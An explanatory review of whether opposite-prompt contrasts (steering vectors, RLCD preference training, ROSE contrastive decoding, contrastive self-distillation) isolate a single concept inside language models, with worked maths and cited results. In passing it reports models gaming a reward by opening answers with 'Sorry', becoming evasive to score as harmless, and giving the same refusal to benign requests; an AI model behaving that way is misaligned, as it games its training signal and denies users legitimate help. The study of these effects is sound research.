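# Do opposite prompts isolate a single concept direction inside language models?

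## What an opposite-prompt contrast is and what isolating a concept would require

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, appends it and repeats the process. In an opposite-prompt contrast, researchers run the model twice, once with wording that asks for some quality and once with wording that asks for the reverse, and use the difference between the two runs. The technique requires no hand-labelled examples, and since about 2023 researchers have used it both to change how models behave and to study what goes on inside them. When they use it to study a model, they infer that if two prompts differ only in harmlessness, for example, then whatever differs inside the model should be its concept of harmlessness. That inference can fail even when the technique works well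 for changing behaviour.

A contrast pair is two prompts or texts meant to differ only in whether they express a concept or its opposite. One example is "(harmless response)" and "(harmful response)", one of several pairs of phrases that Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, inserted just before the model's answer. If a user asked how to get into a neighbour's email account, the model might decline and suggest talking to the neighbour when the prompt includes "harmless", but start listing passwords to try when it includes "harmful".

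There are three places to take the difference. The first is in the finished answers, which Yang and colleagues turned into training data by marking the "harmless" answer as the better of the two. The second is in the logits, the scores the model gives each possible next token before it picks one. In *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024) subtract a multiple of the logits under an unsafe prompt from the logits under a safe one. The third is inside the model, the only place where "concept direction" has a literal meaning.

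A model of this kind is a stack of layers. While it processes text, it holds a list of numbers for each token at each layer, and that list is the token's activation at that layer. Every layer reads the running list and adds something to it, so the list works like a shared ledger. Its name is the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the list into logits, and the logits into probabilities. In GPT-2-XL, an older model that features in early experiments, the list has 1,600 entries, so each activation is a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and the difference between two activations is a vector in that space. Ignore the vector's length and what remains is a direction, a line through the space. To compare two directions $u$ and $v$, researchers use cosine similarity,

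$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and -1 when they point in opposite ways.

### From one pair to hundreds

The usual recipe subtracts one average from another. Write $h(x)$ for the activation that a text $x$ produces at some chosen layer and token, $P$ for the set of texts that express the concept, and $N$ for the set that expresses its opposite. The difference-in-means vector is

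$$v=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}h(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}h(x).$$

Steering means adding this vector to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model generates text:

$$h' = h+\alpha v.$$

A vector used this way is called a steering vector, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Positive values enhance the concept and negative values suppress it, as Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) note in describing their steering toolkit, EasySteer. Some researchers add the vector at the start of the prompt, while others add it at every token after the prompt. Some also rescale $v$ to length 1 first. Because of these differences, a strength of 2 in one paper is not directly comparable to a strength of 2 in another.

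The idea that subtraction can yield a concept predates today's language models. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that, in the word vectors a network had learned, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". But accuracy on such analogies depended on the test. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, report that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in an early test and under 30% in a larger one. For models that generate text, Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2025), in *Dialz*, trace steering back to work from 2020 that used a trained classifier to shift activations, and to work from 2022 that used numerical optimisation to find a steering vector for each target sentence.

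Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, describe a method called Activation Addition that requires no search and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It needs only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They pad the two to the same number of tokens, run the model on each, and subtract the second prompt's activations from the first's at one layer. They then multiply the difference by a coefficient and add it to the model's activations while it processes a new prompt. Given the words "I hate you because", the steered model wrote about how beautiful the other person was. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2-XL's continuations that contained wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%.

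Later in 2023, in *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues moved to sets of pairs, typically built from 5 to 128 texts. They mostly took the first principal component of the differences, the axis along which the differences vary most, instead of averaging them. They also tried recomputing the contrast for every input, which steered more strongly but required running the model several times.

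Contrastive activation addition, from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023), became the standard version. Each pair repeats a multiple-choice question, ending once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the letter of the other answer. The differences in activations at that letter are averaged over a dataset to produce a vector. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (consenting to modification, for instance) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, though the same kind of vector did change free-form answers in the intended direction.

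Panickssery and colleagues gave two reasons for preferring many matched pairs to one. Averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces noise, and holding the question constant cancels confounds, meaning anything other than the target concept that differs systematically between the two sides. Whether confounds cancel depends entirely on how the pairs are written, not on how many are averaged.

### Why the difference is a mixture

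Seeing this requires an assumption about how activations encode meaning, and almost everyone in the field relies on the linear representation hypothesis. In the wording that Elhage and colleagues popularised in 2022, the hypothesis is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues distinguish several readings. The strong one, that *all* features are directions, is false because models encode days of the week, for example, around a circle. The weak one, that *some* features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be counted among the features that aren't directions. A third reading, from Park and colleagues, concerns counterfactual pairs like "king" and "queen", and requires, among other things, that adding a vector change the concept. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*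 (2026) also concludes that this is a family of hypotheses rather than a single one.

Lee and colleagues propose instead to limit the claim to one feature, in one model, at one place in that model, on one body of text. Their best illustration comes from Nanda and colleagues, who examined a small network trained on records of games of Othello. A linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, could tell black stones from white ones only 62 to 75% of the time, but could tell "my stone" from "your stone" 99% of the time. The activations contained the information about the board, but it was organised by a distinction that the experimenters had not first thought to draw. "Harmless versus harmful" is also the experimenters' distinction, and a model might organise the same texts by whether to comply, or by how angry they sound.

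Grant the hypothesis anyway, for every feature that matters. Then an activation is a sum of feature directions, each weighted by how much of the feature the text contains:

$$h(x)=b+\sum_k c_k(x)\,d_k+e(x).$$

Here $d_k$ is the direction of feature $k$, with length 1, $c_k(x)$ is the amount of that feature in the text, $b$ is a constant and $e(x)$ is whatever is peculiar to the text. Put this into the difference-in-means formula. The constant cancels, and so does every feature that is equally common on both sides. What survives is

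$$v=\sum_k \Delta_k\,d_k+\text{noise},$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the average amount of feature $k$ in the positive texts minus the average amount in the negative ones. Nothing in this sum marks out the feature that the experimenter had in mind. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, start from the same equation in matrix form. Their example is a pair of descriptions, a pretty pink round matte frame and an ugly grey round metallic one. The shape and the object cancel. Beauty, colour and texture do not.

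Suppose the "harmless" prompts shift harmlessness by 2, politeness by 1.5 and refusal by 1, and these three features have perpendicular directions. Leaving noise aside, the length of $v$ is $\sqrt{2^2+1.5^2+1^2}=\sqrt{7.25}\approx 2.69$. Its cosine is $2/2.69\approx 0.74$ with the harmlessness direction, 0.56 with politeness and 0.37 with refusal. Harmlessness is the largest component, and steering with $v$ will produce more harmless text, but $v$ is 42 degrees away from the harmlessness direction.

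More data does not fix that. Suppose the noise from a single pair has length 4 and is perpendicular to all three features. Averaging over $n$ independent pairs divides its length by $\sqrt{n}$ but leaves each $\Delta_k$ unchanged. Balancing the pairs for politeness, so that both sides are equally courteous, removes the politeness difference of 1.5 but does not reduce the noise.

| Number of pairs | Cosine with harmlessness, politeness unbalanced | Cosine with harmlessness, politeness balanced |
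|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| no limit | 0.74 | 0.89 |

Ten balanced pairs beat any number of unbalanced ones. (The remaining gap between 0.89 and 1 is refusal, which nobody has balanced yet.)

The numbers in this example are invented, but *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) reports a real experiment with the same structure. The researchers took ten concepts from a steering benchmark, sorted the example instructions into five topics, and built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic. The steering vector for each concept was its mean activation minus the average over all classes. With the skewed data, the vector's cosine with the topic direction reached 0.849, so its cosine with any direction perpendicular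 to the topic could be at most 0.53. The steering score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic component from the skewed vector raised the score to 0.583, which shows that this component caused the drop. The experiment is good evidence that difference-in-means vectors absorb whatever is unbalanced in the data. Because the imbalance was deliberate and large, the result doesn't show how unbalanced ordinary contrast pairs are.

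There is reason to expect a fair amount of imbalance between opposite prompts. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, warn that positive and negative prompts often differ in length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and framing, and that any of these differences can end up in the vector. Even the tightly matched pairs of Panickssery and colleagues differ in whether the last token is "A" or "B", and their activations always separate by that letter. If "A" marked the behaviour more often than "B" did, the average would therefore include the letter as well as the behaviour.

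Some confounds are much harder to shuffle than letters. Joshi and colleagues prove that their method can recover separate concepts from pairs in which several concepts change at once, but the proof requires sufficiently varied data. Without it, two concepts might always change together. Harmlessness and refusal come close to doing so. For a request to break into an email account, nearly every harmless answer is some sort of refusal, and no fully harmful answer is. Adding more requests like this one cannot separate the two concepts. That would require requests where the harmless answer is not a refusal, or refusals unrelated to harm.

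Even with perfectly balanced pairs, the directions themselves may overlap. If the directions for politeness and harmlessness have a cosine of 0.5, moving one unit along harmlessness also moves the activation half a unit along politeness, even if the harmlessness direction is exactly right. Entanglement means that moving activations along one concept's direction also changes another concept or behaviour. In practice it can be hard to tell from a confound. *ICON decomposition* (2026) cites an example from image models, where "beard" and "necktie" occur together almost only in pictures of men. The directions trained for the two concepts were nearly the same, and steering an image generator toward neckties also produced moustaches. The cause could be the training pictures, the model's own encoding, or both.

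### Four tests

Zou and colleagues sorted the possible evidence that a contrast has isolated a concept by type of experiment: correlating a direction with the concept, manipulating the direction, removing it, and restoring it after removal. These experiments mainly test whether a direction matters. Testing whether it is the *right* direction requires slightly different questions, and four seem to be enough.

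*Selectivity* means changing the target concept without changing anything else. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) adopts a strict version from Park and colleagues, in which adding any amount of one concept's direction must leave the probabilities of other concepts unchanged. No experimenter can check every other concept, so in practice a vector is selective only relative to the concepts the experimenter measured. A test for harmlessness that doesn't score politeness cannot detect the 1.5 in the example above. Selectivity is also the only test that applies directly to contrasts in training data or logits, where researchers can still count side effects even if there is no direction to inspect.

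*Stability* means that other pairs give the same direction. In the worked example, two separate batches of 100 unbalanced pairs would give vectors with a cosine of about 0.98 to each other because they share the same confound, yet each has a cosine of only 0.73 with harmlessness. A stricter test uses different kinds of pairs, with other phrases, other requests, or stories instead of questions. Even this test can make a vector look better than it is, since the unbalanced and balanced versions in the example still have a cosine of 0.83 in the absence of noise. Low agreement is evidence against any claim to have found *the* direction, but high agreement between very similar datasets is only weak evidence for it.

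*Uniqueness* means that no other direction would do as well. Joshi and colleagues treat this as a question of identifiability. A method is identifiable if, with enough data, it provably recovers the true underlying factors, apart from their order and scale. Without that guarantee, two runs of the same method can produce different answers that fit equally well. Uniqueness is easy to confuse with stability. Zou and colleagues extracted truthfulness directions from three different sources and used them to answer questions in a benchmark of common misconceptions. Average accuracy across three sizes of Llama 2 was 56.8%, 60.6% and 60.7%, and they took the agreement as a sign of one consistent internal concept of truth. They may be right, but accuracy would also be similar if several different directions each worked about equally well. Distinguishing these possibilities would require comparing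 the directions themselves.

*Causal role* refers to whether the model itself uses the direction. Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that a feature can be read from the activations from the claim that later layers rely on it to produce the output, two claims that the literature tends to conflate. A linear probe can establish only the first claim, and testing the second requires an intervention. Where a contrast looks mixed, *Contrastive Projection* (2026), which holds that a contrast between two items "rarely lands on a single axis", recommends building a separate contrast for each suspected component and injecting each one alone to measure its effect on the prediction.

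### Why good steering is not enough

Most papers that introduce a steering vector show that it steers the model. This doesn't confirm that the vector passes any of the first three tests of whether it is the concept.

In the example, suppose that a grader scores each answer for harmlessness. Moving the activation one unit along the pure harmlessness direction raises the score by 1. The score also rises by 0.5 per unit of politeness and 0.5 per unit of refusal, because courteous answers and refusals tend to look safe. Steering one unit along the mixed vector therefore raises the score by $(2+0.75+0.5)/2.69\approx 1.21$, so an experimenter who picks vectors by their steering score would reject the pure one.

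Successful steering doesn't show that a vector is selective, because the score measures only the intended change. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) collects cases where tests found other effects. A vector for happiness also made a model comply with harmful requests, and steering along a feature for awareness of gender bias made age bias worse. Both vectors would have passed a test of whether they steer. Successful steering doesn't show stability either, because the vector comes from one set of pairs, and other pairs might have given a different vector.

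Many different steering vectors can change a score by the same amount. To a first approximation, the change is the dot product of the steering vector with a fixed vector of sensitivities. In a space of 1,600 dimensions, fixing the value of that dot product still leaves 1,599 degrees of freedom, so vectors with the same effect on the score can have different effects on everything else. The approximation breaks down for large steering vectors, but the conclusion doesn't require it to be very accurate.

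Causal role is where steering does earn some credit. If adding a vector reliably changes the output in the expected way, then the later layers respond to it, and under the definition of Lee and colleagues that is the kind of evidence the claim calls for. The credit is partial, because strong steering can push activations outside the range that ordinary text produces, as Xenos and colleagues point out, and a model's response out there may say little about its usual workings. Removal stays closer to the model's normal operation. One subtracts from each activation its component along $v$,

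$$h' = h-\frac{h\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v,$$

and checks whether the behaviour goes away. Yet the mixed vector causes trouble here as well. Removing it takes out some of the model's refusal along with some of its harmlessness, so if the model then starts helping people into their neighbours' email, the refusal component alone could be the reason.

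## Training on answers to opposite prompts: the RLCD experiments

Yang and colleagues designed reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD) to train language models to behave well without expensive human comparisons. In 2023, the usual method was to show people pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer they would prefer, and then train the first model to write answers that the second one scores highly. One alternative, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), has a language model compare the answers instead. Another, context distillation, uses no comparisons. Researchers prompt the model to behave well, collect its answers, and fine-tune it to answer that way without the prompt.

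RLCD takes the pairs from RLAIF and the altered prompt from context distillation. For harmlessness it works like this:

1. Take a conversation that stops where the assistant is about to answer, and make two copies. Just before the answer, insert "(harmless response)" in the positive copy, $p_+$, and "(harmful response)" in the negative copy, $p_-$.
2. Sample one answer from each copy, using a base model that nobody has yet trained to be an assistant.
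3. Label the answer to $p_+$ as the preferred one, without reading either.
4. Train a preference model on the labelled pairs. It gives each answer a score, and training pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's.
5. Use that score as the reward in reinforcement learning, with a penalty that keeps the model close to where it started.

Step 3 is new. In RLAIF, both answers come from the same prompt and are often about equally good or bad, so the labelling model has little basis for choosing between them. In one conversation, the user wanted to smear somebody, and both RLAIF answers helped with the wording. With opposite prompts, one answer called the smear a bad idea and the other encouraged the user.

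Yang and colleagues give two rules for writing the prompts. The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to produce the desired quality, and the two should otherwise look as similar as possible. They suggest that the second rule, which is meant to keep out confounds, often deserves more attention than the first, because training amplifies even a small contrast in wording.

It's a good rule, but it matches the prompts, and the preference model never sees the inserted phrases. It sees answers, and changing one word in a prompt can change an answer's length, tone and opening along with its ethics. A short calculation shows what the preference model does with such differences. It treats $\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$ as the probability that answer $a$ is the preferred one, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Write $P_+(o)$ and $P_-(o)$ for the probability of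 answer $o$ under the two prompts. Given two answers in random order, the chance that $a$ is the one from the positive prompt is

$$\frac{P_+(a)P_-(b)}{P_+(a)P_-(b)+P_+(b)P_-(a)}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{P_+(a)}{P_-(a)}-\log\frac{P_+(b)}{P_-(b)}\right).$$

With one pair of phrases and unlimited data, the best possible score is therefore $r(o)=\log P_+(o)/P_-(o)$, plus a constant. This score measures how strongly an answer indicates which prompt produced it. Harmlessness affects the score because it helps identify the prompt, but every other feature that helps identify the prompt affects it too, much as every unbalanced feature ends up in a difference-in-means vector. If answers open with "Sorry" ten times as often under the positive prompt, that opening adds $\log 10\approx 2.3$ to the score, whatever comes next.

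Yang and colleagues' theoretical analysis doesn't address this problem, because it reduces each answer to a single number, the true amount of the desired quality, and leaves out other qualities such as politeness. With this simplification, they show why RLCD's labels should be cleaner. If the two prompts' averages are three standard deviations apart, RLCD's label is right 57.4% of the time even among pairs whose true values are almost equal, compared with 52.8% for an AI labeller whose errors are as large as the spread among the answers.

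### Better than AI labels, but why?

For the harmlessness experiments, Yang and colleagues used just over 40,000 conversations, many containing offensive material, and randomly chose one of 16 pairs of phrases for each. They always trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, but generated the data with either that model or a 30-billion-parameter version. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers on 1,000 examples. Human annotators compared answers on 200 examples, and the researchers rescaled their scores so that the two models' scores add up to 9.

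| RLCD compared with | Model that generated the data | GPT-4 preferred RLCD | Human score, RLCD / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B without training | 7B | 82.8% | 5.44 / 3.56 |
| RLAIF | 7B | 84.8% | 5.62 / 3.38 |
| Context distillation | 7B | 69.7% | 4.51 / 4.49 |
| RLAIF | 30B | 60.3% | 4.71 / 4.29 |
| Context distillation | 30B | 64.5% | 4.80 / 4.20 |

RLCD clearly beat RLAIF with the smaller model's data. Its advantage over context distillation, which uses only the positive prompt, is much less clear. GPT-4 preferred RLCD by 69.7 to 30.3, while the human annotators scored the two as practically equal. (On the examples that both judged, and where GPT-4 expressed a preference, the two kinds of judge agreed 70.7% of the time.)

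Even if GPT-4 was right, that comparison doesn't show what the negative prompt contributed. Context distillation also lacks a preference model and reinforcement learning, and any of the three differences could explain the gap. Yang and colleagues also tested a variant that keeps the reinforcement learning but drops the negative prompt. Both answers come from $p_+$, and a language model picks the better one. RLCD beat this variant 81.2 to 18.8, and they attribute the result to the contrast between the prompts.

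That conclusion is premature, because the variant also went back to AI labels, and LLaMA-7B's labels were very poor. A preference model trained on its harmlessness labels picked the answer that humans preferred only 35.6% of the time, well below chance. In another experiment, LLaMA-7B relabelled the pairs generated from opposite prompts, and ordinary RLCD won 86.0 to 14.0. Opposite prompts with bad labels therefore did no better against RLCD than plain RLAIF had. When the 30B model generated and relabelled the data, RLCD won by only 54.6 to 45.4. Most of RLCD's advantage over RLAIF at the small scale seems to come from better labels.

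One could isolate the negative prompt's effect by pairing each answer to $p_+$ with an answer to the unaltered prompt, labelling the pairs automatically as in step 3, and keeping the rest of the procedure the same, but the RLCD experiments don't include this comparison. Later work on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a related algorithm that trains a model on preference pairs without a separate preference model, suggests that the negative prompt might add little. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the preferred answers, and that widening the contrast between preferred and rejected answers helps largely because it improves the preferred ones. Whether this also holds for RLCD's reinforcement learning is an open question.

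The preference model shows more directly what the labels captured. On 2,000 pairs that people had labelled for harmlessness, RLCD's preference model picked the same answer as the humans 52.4% of the time, or 55.9% with data from the 30B model, where chance is 50%. For helpfulness, the figures were 64.4% and 66.7%. Part of the problem was in the automatic labels used for training. A separate reward model, trained on human preferences, agreed with only 54% of RLCD's harmlessness labels at the 7B scale and 60% at the 30B scale.

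Yet the same separate reward model scored RLCD's final answers as more harmless than any rival method's. With the 7B data, RLCD scored 1.43, against 1.11 for RLAIF and 0.80 for context distillation. So the training moved behaviour in the intended direction even though the preference model behind it barely matched human judgments of harm. Errors in the human labels, and the somewhat different instructions the annotators followed, may partly explain the poor match. Still, a reward can improve a behaviour without measuring the concept well, and RLCD seems to be an example.

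### What else separated the answers

The 16 pairs of phrases cover a wide range of qualities. Three mention helpfulness, and two of those also mention honesty. The others contrast lawful with illegal, thoughtful with thoughtless, family-friendly with inappropriate, or "a very kind person" with "a really evil person". Yang and colleagues wrote them to match 16 labelling instructions from earlier work on AI feedback, which covered a similar range. Someone who wants a decent assistant might be happy to get all of these qualities at once, but nothing in this mixture pushes a preference model trained on it to represent harmlessness separately from kindness or good sense.

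The two prompts also differ in how they label the assistant's earlier answers, if there are any. To increase the contrast, RLCD gives those answers the *opposite* label from the next one. In $p_+$ it labels the earlier answers "harmful" and the next one "harmless", and in $p_-$ it does the reverse. In both prompts, the next answer is therefore meant to break with the earlier ones, and that part should cancel. But the same earlier answers have opposite labels in the two prompts, so what counts as "harmless" in a given prompt depends on what the assistant said before.

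Yang and colleagues noticed that models trained with RLCD quickly learned to begin most answers with "Thank you" or "Sorry", which was an easy way to raise the reward. The calculation above would predict this for any opening that is more common under the positive prompt. They cut many mentions of politeness from the phrases, though they conceded that such openings do make an answer more harmless in a trivial sense. This removes one cause of polite answers but doesn't guarantee that answers to the "kind" and "evil" prompts are equally polite, and the evaluation didn't score politeness separately.

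In a follow-up, Yang and colleagues used only four pairs of phrases, all about harm: harmless and harmful, non-toxic and toxic, ethical and unethical, inoffensive and offensive. RLCD won by nearly the same margins as before, 80.3 to 19.7 against RLAIF and 69.1 to 30.9 against context distillation. But the model now often wrote answers that were irrelevant to the conversation, and such answers are very unlikely to be harmful. The broader set of phrases had probably limited this, since an answer that ignores the user is neither helpful nor thoughtful. Restricting the prompts to harm therefore left confounds in the answers, because an answer can be harmless by being evasive as well as by being ethical.

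GPT-4 did not penalise evasive answers much when judging harmlessness. A model trained with a version of RLAIF that put worked examples in the labelling prompt, using labels from the 30B model, beat RLCD on harmlessness by 57.9 to 42.1. Yet it gave nearly the same apology, that it wasn't sure how to help, to a person asking for ethnic insults and to a person who had only mentioned a flight from Los Angeles to Atlanta.

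RLCD also made the model's harmlessness answers more repetitive. In a sample of 10,000 words, 11.0% were distinct, compared with 22.9% before training and 25.9% under RLAIF. Yang and colleagues attribute this to repetitive wording in refusals, many of which were correct. With data from the 30B model the figure was 21.3%, so opposite prompts don't inevitably cause this repetition. On the helpfulness task, the model trained with RLCD on 7B data wrote 118 tokens on average, compared with about 35 for both RLAIF and context distillation. Longer answers may be more helpful, as Yang and colleagues suggest, but a judge biased toward long answers would also rate them higher.

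### Testing the subtraction on right and wrong solutions

Later methods kept the contrasting answers but trained on them with DPO. *PopAlign* (2024) generates pairs with the phrases "(good response)" and "(bad response)", among several other contrasts. "Good" is an even broader word than "harmless". *Open Character Training* (2025) gives assistants a chosen personality. A teacher model writes the preferred answers under a system prompt that lists the desired traits, and the model being trained writes the rejected ones. The two sets of answers differ in which model wrote them as well as in the traits, so the contrast can include any habit that distinguishes the teacher from the student.

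The most careful tests of what a contrast isolates come from research on mathematical reasoning, where it is easy to check whether an answer is right. This research starts from a technique called self-distillation, in which a model writes a solution to a problem and then recomputes the probability of each token with a reference solution in its prompt. Training rewards the tokens that became more likely and penalises those that became less likely. The reference is meant to add knowledge of the right answer, but seeing a solution also changes how the model writes.

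In *RLCSD*, Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026) sorted tokens into "task" tokens, such as numerals and operators, and "style" tokens, such as "Wait" and "Therefore", and measured how much a correct reference changed the log-probability of each kind. The average change was 0.263 for style tokens and 0.083 for task tokens, so most of the training signal was about how to write rather than what the answer is.

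Their remedy is an opposite prompt. They show the model a wrong solution in exactly the same template, down to the words "Correct final answer", and subtract:

$$e_t=\log \pi(y_t\mid x,\text{right},y_{<t})-\log \pi(y_t\mid x,\text{wrong},y_{<t}).$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x$ is the problem, and $\pi$ is the model's probability. In practice they average the probabilities over four wrong solutions, because there are many ways to be wrong. RLCD's preference model approximates the same log-ratio for whole answers, but here it is computed for each token. The gap between style and task tokens shrank substantially. This result tests selectivity, but only roughly, since "Wait" counts as style even when it marks the point where the model starts to correct its own mistake.

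Pan and colleagues also ran the kind of comparison that RLCD lacks. They kept the algorithm fixed and trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with and without the negative side. Adding it raised average accuracy from 74.8% to 78.4% on mathematics and from 61.5% to 68.2% on logic puzzles. Adding the same contrast to two other self-distillation methods produced gains of only 1.0 and 1.4 points on mathematics, and 0.9 and 0.1 on the puzzles. So the negative side can itself improve accuracy, but how much depends heavily on the method it is added to.

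*On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) tested each half of the contrast separately. Training a model toward the predictions it makes when shown a correct solution made its answers shorter and more confident. Training it away from the predictions it makes when shown an incorrect solution made its answers longer, until they hit the length limit and accuracy collapsed. As a control, the paper also trained the model away from the predictions it makes when shown a *correct* solution. If the signal depended on correctness, this should have had the opposite effect to training away from the incorrect-solution predictions, but the answers grew again. In a version of Qwen3-4B without a separate reasoning mode, they went from 3,800 to 9,300 tokens in 20 training steps, while accuracy barely changed, from 63.8% to 64.2%. By step 29, every answer exceeded the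 limit. Most of the one-sided signal therefore came from showing the model any solution, whether correct or not.

When Baumann and colleagues combined the two halves with equal weight, accuracy rose steadily and length grew only gradually. This is the best evidence here that subtracting an opposite prompt removes something both sides share. But the cancellation was incomplete and depended on how the reference solutions were written. In three runs on a word puzzle, the contrasted concept was always correctness, but the reasoning got longer in one run and shorter in the other two. The model started with about 6,000 tokens of reasoning per answer. This roughly doubled, to 12,800, when the right and wrong references were the model's own solutions with the reasoning included. It fell to 1,200 when the researchers stripped the reasoning from both references, and to 600 when they also replaced the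 right one with an expert's solution.

Another method uses only the negative side. Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, have the model write a prompt describing a flawed version of itself, such as a careless reasoner, and then train it away from what it would say under that prompt. Since careless reasoners also use commas, they add a gate,

$$G_t=\max\big(0,\;\pi_{\text{neg}}(y_t)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)\big),$$

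which penalises a token only if the negative prompt made it more likely than the plain prompt did. Accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 points for models of three sizes. The gate spares whatever the negative prompt leaves alone, but it can't tell carelessness from a breezy tone if the prompt produces both.

Training a model on "not careless" could plausibly teach it to think out loud, which might explain those gains. Pei and colleagues report them for Qwen3 models with the reasoning mode switched off. Baumann and colleagues found that pushing Qwen3-4B away from a version of itself given the solution could switch that mode back on. This raised accuracy, but never above that of the same model with the mode simply enabled. In Negative Self-Distillation, the gate and an additional penalty for drifting from the original model may prevent this, so this explanation is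 only a suspicion.

### Subtracting one model's weights from another's

The contrast can also move from the answers to the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tune one copy of a model on answers to the positive prompt and another on answers to the negative prompt, and subtract. This builds on task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2023 and which *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews. A task vector is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before, $\tau=\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_0$. Adding it to a model gives the model the skill, and subtracting it is a way to unlearn the skill. For two opposite fine-tunes the starting weights drop out,

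$$\tau_+-\tau_-=\theta_+-\theta_-,$$

and so does anything that both copies learned equally, such as the format of the training data.

*Personality Vector* (2025) provides some evidence of how large that common part can be. The researchers made ten task vectors, one for a high and one for a low level of each of five personality traits. The cosines across the ten vectors were above 0.3, whereas the two vectors for a trait would have a negative cosine if "high" and "low" were opposite ends of an axis in weight space. The researchers note that all ten share the function of holding a conversation in character. If a common component accounts for a cosine of 0.3, it makes up about 30% of each vector's squared length.

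Subtracting low from high would remove that component but not confounds. If the talkative character's training answers were also more cheerful, $\theta_+-\theta_-$ would contain cheerfulness.

### Why none of this measures a direction

RLCD's experiments record answers and scores, but not activations before or after training. The results would be the same whether training had strengthened a single harmlessness direction, slightly changed a dozen unrelated features, or mostly taught the model to refuse. Comparing the weights before and after training wouldn't give a direction in activation space either, because at a layer with input $z$, a weight change $\Delta W$ adds $\Delta W z$ to the output, which can point in a different direction for every token.

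In practice it often doesn't. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights alone. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examines the vectors that such an add-on contributes at 40 tokens, half of them from the training data and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. For nearly all the tasks examined, almost every pair of these vectors had a cosine close to 1 or -1. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) goes a step further and replaces each add-on's contribution with its average, the same constant vector at every token. Models fine-tuned on character traits kept 88% of what they had gained. With the constant part removed and the rest left in place, they kept 33%. So fine-tuning on a trait may often amount to little more than installing a steering vector. (If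 so, supplying the vector from outside should leave training less to do, which is the idea behind preventative steering.)

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, show how to establish this for training on prompted answers. A teacher model with a system prompt such as "You love cats" wrote sequences of numbers, and a student model fine-tuned on those numbers came to favour cats. The researchers computed the teacher's difference-in-means vector between the trait prompt and a neutral one, and compared it with the shift that fine-tuning caused in the student. The two became closely aligned during training, while students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher stayed at a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding the student's vector to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced the preference. Resetting the student's activations along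 that vector to their original values removed over half of the trait behaviour.

One could make the same measurements for RLCD by recording the shift in activations that training causes, comparing it with the difference between $p_+$ and $p_-$, and then adding and removing the shift. The results might be less clear, though. Blank and colleagues contrasted a trait with a neutral prompt rather than its opposite, and their students imitated the teacher's text directly, with no preference model in between. They also found the effect weaker and less consistent when training changed all of a model's weights instead of a LoRA add-on.

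A clean result would also not show what a learned direction represents. Blank and colleagues repeated the experiment with teachers steered by random vectors, which represent no particular concept, and the students learned those too.

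## Subtracting an unsafe prompt's predictions at each token: the ROSE experiments

Unlike RLCD, reverse prompt contrastive decoding, or ROSE, leaves the model's weights alone and uses opposite prompts while the model is writing. Zhong and colleagues introduced it in 2024 as a cheap way to make small open models safer. The model processes each request twice, once under a positive system prompt and once under a reverse one that invites bad behaviour, which roughly doubles the computation. If $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the two sets of logits for the next token, ROSE takes the token with the highest value of

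$$z^+-a\,z^-,$$

appends it to both copies of the text, and repeats. The factor $a$ sets how much of the reverse prompt's prediction to subtract.

Suppose someone asks how to make a bomb. Under the positive prompt, the opening "First" has a logit of 5 and "Sorry" has 4, so the model would normally start listing steps. Under the reverse prompt, the logits are 6 and 2. With $a=0.5$, "First" scores $5-3=2$ and "Sorry" scores $4-1=3$, so the answer begins with an apology. (The numbers are invented.)

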